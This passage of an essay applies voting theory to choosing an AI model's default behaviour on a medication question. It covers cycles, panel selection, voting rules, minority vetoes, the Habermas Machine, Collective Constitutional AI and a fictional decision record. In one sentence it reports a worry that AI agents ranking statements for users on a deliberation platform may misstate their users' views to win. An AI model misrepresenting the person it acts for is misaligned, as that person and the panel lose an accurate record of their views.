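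The theorems also treat each prompt separately and assume a finite list of replies with accurate shares for every pair. A language model uses the same network for all prompts, so improving its replies to one can make its replies to another worse. The preference model must estimate shares for replies that no annotator has seen. Self-play tests only replies that the current model writes, so it may never discover a reply that would beat them all. Maura-Rivero and colleagues avoided this difficulty by adding all three colours to the training batches, but nobody can add every possible answer to a medical question.

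An exact maximal lottery gives no probability to a reply that everyone ranks below another, but an approximate one may give it some. For a question as important as the medication one, a developer may do better to compute the lottery for the four behaviours directly, train the model to produce them in those proportions, and count how often it produces each.

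## Choosing one behaviour with a panel of stakeholders

Leading AI developers now write down how their models should behave, in documents often called constitutions. Suppose a developer asks a panel of 100 people to choose the rule for the medication question, and they vote as in the original example. A (information and advice to see a doctor), B (questions first) and C (information without advice) form a cycle, and D (refusal) loses to all three.

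Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that developers should use voting theory to handle such disagreements. They expect that counting more people's views will be fairer, that a varied group will be less likely to overlook something important, and that people will be more likely to accept a system they helped to shape. The usual alternative is for a developer's own staff to decide. Conitzer and colleagues quote Anthropic's researchers, who said they had put together an early constitution "in a fairly ad-hoc way" for research purposes.

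### From the invitation to the published result

The choice of members matters most, because it determines the sizes of the majorities. Conitzer and colleagues start with everyone the system will affect. If there are too many to ask, the developer can draw a representative sample, as organisers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives. Small children and others who can't state a preference need someone to speak for them. Reserving seats for organisations is riskier than drawing members at random, because moving 11 seats to groups that favour refusal would make D the winner, and organised members can coordinate false ballots. Doctors and pharmacists can brief the panel without voting.

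In *Earning a Social License for Transformative AI*, Frazier (2026) proposes a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans who would study AI for three months and then serve for two years. The council would select three constitutions, and a developer would have to adopt one of them to win federal contracts.

Panel members who are short of time might want an AI agent to represent them. *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026) describes a public platform where AI agents interview their users, then write opinions and rank proposals for them. Opinions that agents wrote from memory resembled one another more than those written after an interview on the topic, with an average similarity of 0.745 against 0.649 (1 means identical). This comparison is rough, because only 33 opinions came from topic interviews. In one deliberation, 36 of 54 opinions began with the same four words. If agents write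 this much alike, 54 of them may provide far less information than 54 people, so members should fill in their own ballots.

Someone also has to draft the options. Frazier's council would only select from constitutions proposed by AI companies, research organisations and petitions with 100,000 signatures. On Habermolt, the agents that rank the statements also write them, and Low and colleagues worry that an agent trying to win may misstate its user's view. An open call lets panel members and outsiders contribute, but it needs a closing date. Habermolt accepts new statements at any time and provisionally places each one at the median of every earlier ranking. Low and colleagues call this placement unbiased, but in the three-voter cycle, a new option placed just above each voter's middle option would beat all three existing options by two votes to one, and one placed just below it would lose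 to all three. If the panel accepts a late option, its members should rank it themselves.

Before the vote, the developer removes options that are unlawful or too dangerous, since ballots don't show how severe a harm would be. Frazier would have a federal body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, assess the risks of each constitution without choosing among them. Keeping these roles separate matters because, in a three-option cycle, whoever excludes one option determines the winner; excluding C, for example, makes A win. The reviewers should therefore work from written criteria, give a reason for each exclusion, and finish before anyone votes.

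Next, the developer should look for near-duplicates, such as one draft of A that recommends "a doctor" and another that recommends "a doctor or pharmacist". The developer can ask whether any member minds which version is on the ballot. If someone does, both should stay, and the developer should choose a voting rule that resists clones.

The developer must fix that rule before the count. Conitzer and colleagues show why with 23 voters and three options, relabelled here:

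| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | X | Y | Z |
| 4 | X | Z | Y |
| 9 | Y | Z | X |
| 4 | Z | X | Y |
| 2 | Z | Y | X |

X beats Y by 12 to 11, Y beats Z by 13 to 10, and Z beats X by 15 to 8. Borda's rule chooses Z, instant-runoff voting chooses X, and ranked pairs chooses Y. Someone who chooses the rule after seeing these ballots can therefore make any of the three options win.

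The rule should also cover ties. In participatory budgeting, where residents vote on how to spend public money, officials can look for projects that might tie and settle their order before computing the result, according to *Tie breaking*. Schulze's own procedure breaks ties with randomly drawn ballots. The Liquid Democracy Journal explains that the online voting system LiquidFeedback instead uses the time each proposal appeared, because voters couldn't verify an electronic draw. Voters could verify a draw based on public lottery numbers, and the result wouldn't depend on who submitted first.

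Afterwards, the developer should publish enough for an outsider to repeat the count, including the anonymous ballots. It should also state the limits of the process. For example, the sample information sheet for the Habermas Machine in *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024) warns that the system doesn't inform participants about the topic.

### Four ways to act on a cycle

Ranked pairs would choose A. A developer that doesn't want a fixed rule to overrule the 60 voters who prefer C to A has four other approaches.

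| Course | Predictability | Equal treatment of users | Minorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draw once and keep the result for a set period | High after the draw | Same behaviour for all | May wait several periods |
| Draw afresh in each conversation | Low | Same chances, different answers | Get a share if their option is in the draw |
| Let users choose | High for each user | Same menu for all | Get their option if it is on the menu |
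| Return the options to the panel | Low until the panel decides | Same behaviour for all | Can bargain, with no guarantee |

With a single draw, users can look up the rule and rely on it. The result needs to stand for a fixed period, or whoever dislikes it will call for another draw. Frazier's constitutions would stand for two years unless new risks required an earlier review. But independent draws can leave an option out for a long time. If B has a 20 per cent chance each time, as under the maximal lottery, it has about a one in three chance of losing five draws in a row. The developer could instead put A, B and C in a random order and give each a term, though this ignores the sizes of the majorities.

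Conitzer and colleagues suggest that fairness may count against always giving the same reply to a controversial question, because any one reply leaves out relevant considerations. Varying the reply suits a question about tax policy better than one about medication, where the user may act on a single reply. Users can also repeat a question until they get the answer they want. If C has a 30 per cent chance in each conversation, someone who starts five conversations has an 83 per cent chance of getting it at least once. An outsider cannot tell from one conversation whether an odd reply is a fault or part of the policy, and even a thousand test conversations would measure a 50 per cent share only to within about 3 points.

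Letting users choose works well if people care mainly about their own conversations. The 40 members who rank refusal first may care more about what the model tells other people, and a personal setting doesn't address that. The panel would still need to pick a default, and would face the same cycle in doing so. Frazier's plan has a similar weakness, because a council faced with three constitutions in a cycle could approve all three and leave the choice to the AI companies.

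Returning the options makes sense when nobody has yet proposed a good compromise. Conitzer and colleagues mention combining several answers in one reply. For the medication question, the model might give the information, advise seeing a doctor and ask one question about the user's situation. The panel would have to rank this reply against the other options, since people who want a short, direct answer may like it less than any of the others. The developer should allow only one such round and announce what happens if it fails, because McKelvey's theorem shows that majority votes on an unlimited series of new proposals can lead to almost any outcome.

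### Permanent minorities

A random draw from the Smith set doesn't give minorities proportional influence. Suppose the panel settles ten rules, and on each one the same 60 members rank one option first while the other 40 rank another first. The majority's favourite is then the Condorcet winner every time, so it is the only member of the Smith set and is chosen for all ten rules. Random ballot would choose the minority's favourite for four of the ten, on average.

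A majoritarian can reply that each rule applies to everyone, so someone has to lose, and it is better to disappoint 40 people than 60. Basic protections belong in the screening stage, where they don't depend on luck. When majorities cycle, each is made up of a different set of people, so the losers of one vote can hope to win another. This reply is persuasive when the same people don't keep losing, but much weaker for a group that loses every time, especially if the screening overlooked a harm that falls mainly on that group.

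*Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz and colleagues, 2026) recommends a limited veto for minorities, which the economist Hervé Moulin devised in the early 1980s. A group with 40 per cent of the votes can block an option if all its members prefer more than 60 per cent of the options to it. For a group with 25 per cent of the votes, the threshold is 75 per cent, and in general the two percentages add up to 100. The options that no group can block form the proportional veto core.

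In the medication example, the 40 voters who want caution can block C because they prefer the other three options, or 75 per cent of the list, to it. The other 60 voters can block D in the same way. No group can block A or B, and A beats B by 65 to 35, so the developer could apply the veto first and then choose A by majority vote.

But if the developer removes D before applying the veto, only B is left. The 40 voters can still block C, since they prefer two thirds of the list to it. The 35 voters who rank A last can now block A, because they also prefer two thirds of the list to it, which is more than the 65 per cent they need. So the choice between A and B depends on whether refusal stays on the list, although both beat it. Chooi and colleagues weight the options by how often a chosen source, such as a language model, would produce them, and acknowledge that voters must find that source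 acceptable. The veto also only helps a minority avoid what it likes least, and the 40 voters still don't get refusal.

An example from Chooi and colleagues makes the case for a veto clearer. A language model writes 99 neutral statements and one that insults a minority. If voters treat the neutral statements as interchangeable and a slight majority prefers the insult, the insult is the Condorcet winner. Under the veto, any group with more than 1 per cent of the votes could block it.

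If users will choose from a menu, a minority can have more than a veto, because it can get its preferred option onto the menu. *AI-Facilitated Collective Judgements* (Revel and Pénigaud, 2025) describes a method called Generative Social Choice, which selects several statements to represent a group. For a menu of three and a panel of 100, it requires that no 34 members all prefer the same omitted option to everything on the menu. The Smith set {A, B, C} fails this test because 40 members prefer D to all three. Any menu of three that passes must include B and D, so a proportional menu has to offer refusal (D), even though it is the one option that loses every majority comparison.

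### The Habermas Machine and Collective Constitutional AI

The Habermas Machine shows how voting can work as part of a deliberation. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024), in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, tested it in experiments with 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. They discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, usually in groups of five, as follows:

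1. Each member privately writes an opinion.
2. A language model drafts 16 group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. Schulze's method picks a winner from the predicted rankings.
3. The system repeats the second step until it has four winners. The members rank these, and Schulze's method picks one.
4. The members criticise that statement, the system drafts revised versions, and the members vote again.

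Members preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time. They preferred the revised winner to the first one in 64 to 68 per cent of cases. In a separate test, revisions that used the members' criticisms ranked higher than revisions that ignored them, so members weren't just preferring whatever came last. This is fairly good evidence for giving a panel one more round. But a default behaviour often has to favour one view, unlike a statement about public policy, which can mention several.

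The experiments also measured how much the statements reflected minority opinions. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average, and their opinions had a weight of 29 per cent in the first statements and 36 per cent in the revised ones. As Chooi and colleagues point out, these are averages, and Schulze's method doesn't guarantee a minority any influence in a particular group.

Tessler and colleagues chose a rule that resists clones so that similar statements wouldn't split the vote. Their main article doesn't say how the system breaks ties or how often the majorities formed a cycle. In such small groups, a cycle usually leads to a tie. With five complete rankings, every margin is one, three or five votes. The margins around a three-way cycle can't add up to more than five, so at least two of them must be one vote. Schulze's method then always leaves at least two of the three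 statements in the cycle tied. Random voters leave 13.9 per cent of such votes without a Condorcet winner. Real members probably produce fewer cycles, but the tie-breaking rule could still decide a noticeable share of the results.

In the 2023 project Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans how an AI model should behave. Participants used Polis, an online platform, to propose principles and to agree, disagree or pass on one another's proposals. They submitted more than 1,100 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The organisers selected principles with high approval across the different opinion groups, merged similar ones and trained a model on the result.

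This method can't produce a majority cycle, because each statement gets its own approval score and scores always form a ranking. But it can produce principles that conflict. Suppose three equal groups want A, C and D, and vote on three principles:

| Principle | Want A | Want C | Want D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about stopping medication | Yes | Yes | No |
| Never answer them without advising the user to see a doctor | Yes | No | Yes |
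| Don't tell users to see a doctor | No | Yes | Yes |

Two thirds of the voters approve each principle, and each voter's views are consistent, but no behaviour satisfies all three principles. Conitzer and colleagues warn of both such inconsistencies and cyclic preferences. When principles conflict, the trained model has to resolve the conflict in a way that nobody has voted on.

As of October 2026, there seems to be no published report of a majority cycle arising when a panel ranked a model's possible behaviours. This is weak evidence about how common such cycles are, since hardly anyone has run a vote that could reveal one.

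### Whether preferences are the right input

Revel and Pénigaud criticise these methods, arguing that people's preferences depend on how they are asked and that no collective will exists independently of the procedure that measures it. They would use tools like the Habermas Machine to help a public understand itself, and they warn against making the results binding. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), Volpe argues that Habermas never held that deliberation should aim at consensus, so optimising for agreement may work against the free exchange he had in mind.

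A more practical objection is that a model giving medical information should meet professional standards whatever people prefer. Screening and expert briefings are the right stages to address this.

Several behaviours may still meet those standards, and then someone's preferences will decide between them. Without a panel, those will be the preferences of the developer's staff. Conitzer and colleagues don't require rankings, and also discuss ratings, approvals, written principles and free comments as inputs.

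Cycles support Revel and Pénigaud's main point. When three reasonable rules produce three different winners from the same ballots, claiming that the public wants any one of them is misleading. The developer can accurately say only that this panel chose A under a rule announced beforehand.

### A decision record

In the following fictional record, the developer decided in advance to use ranked pairs if a cycle remained after one attempt at a compromise.

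| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | What should the model do when an adult asks whether to stop a prescribed medicine? |
| Voters | A random sample of 100 adults; two doctors and a pharmacist briefed them but didn't vote |
| Options | A: information and advice to see a doctor; B: questions first; C: information without advice; D: refusal |
| Exclusions | Telling the user to stop or continue (unsafe without an examination); contacting the user's doctor without consent (unlawful) |
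| Merged drafts | "See a doctor" and "see a doctor or pharmacist"; no member objected |
| Rule announced before the vote | Condorcet winner if there is one; otherwise one round for compromises and a new vote; then ranked pairs, with a public draw for any tie that affects the winner |
| Majorities | A beats B 65–35; B beats C 75–25; C beats A 60–40; A, B and C each beat D 60–40 |
| Smith set | A, B and C |
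| Compromise round | E, a link to the medicine's official leaflet, lost to A 58–42, to B 55–45 and to C 52–48 |
| Result | A |
| Main objection and reply | 60 members prefer C to A, but larger majorities prefer A to B and B to C |
| Outvoted minority | 40 members ranked refusal first; A was their second choice among the original four |
| Closeness | B would have won if three of those 40 had ranked the original options B, C, A, D |
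| Review | After two years, or sooner if there is evidence of harm |
| Published with this record | Anonymous ballots, briefing papers, full reasons for exclusions, and the code for the count |
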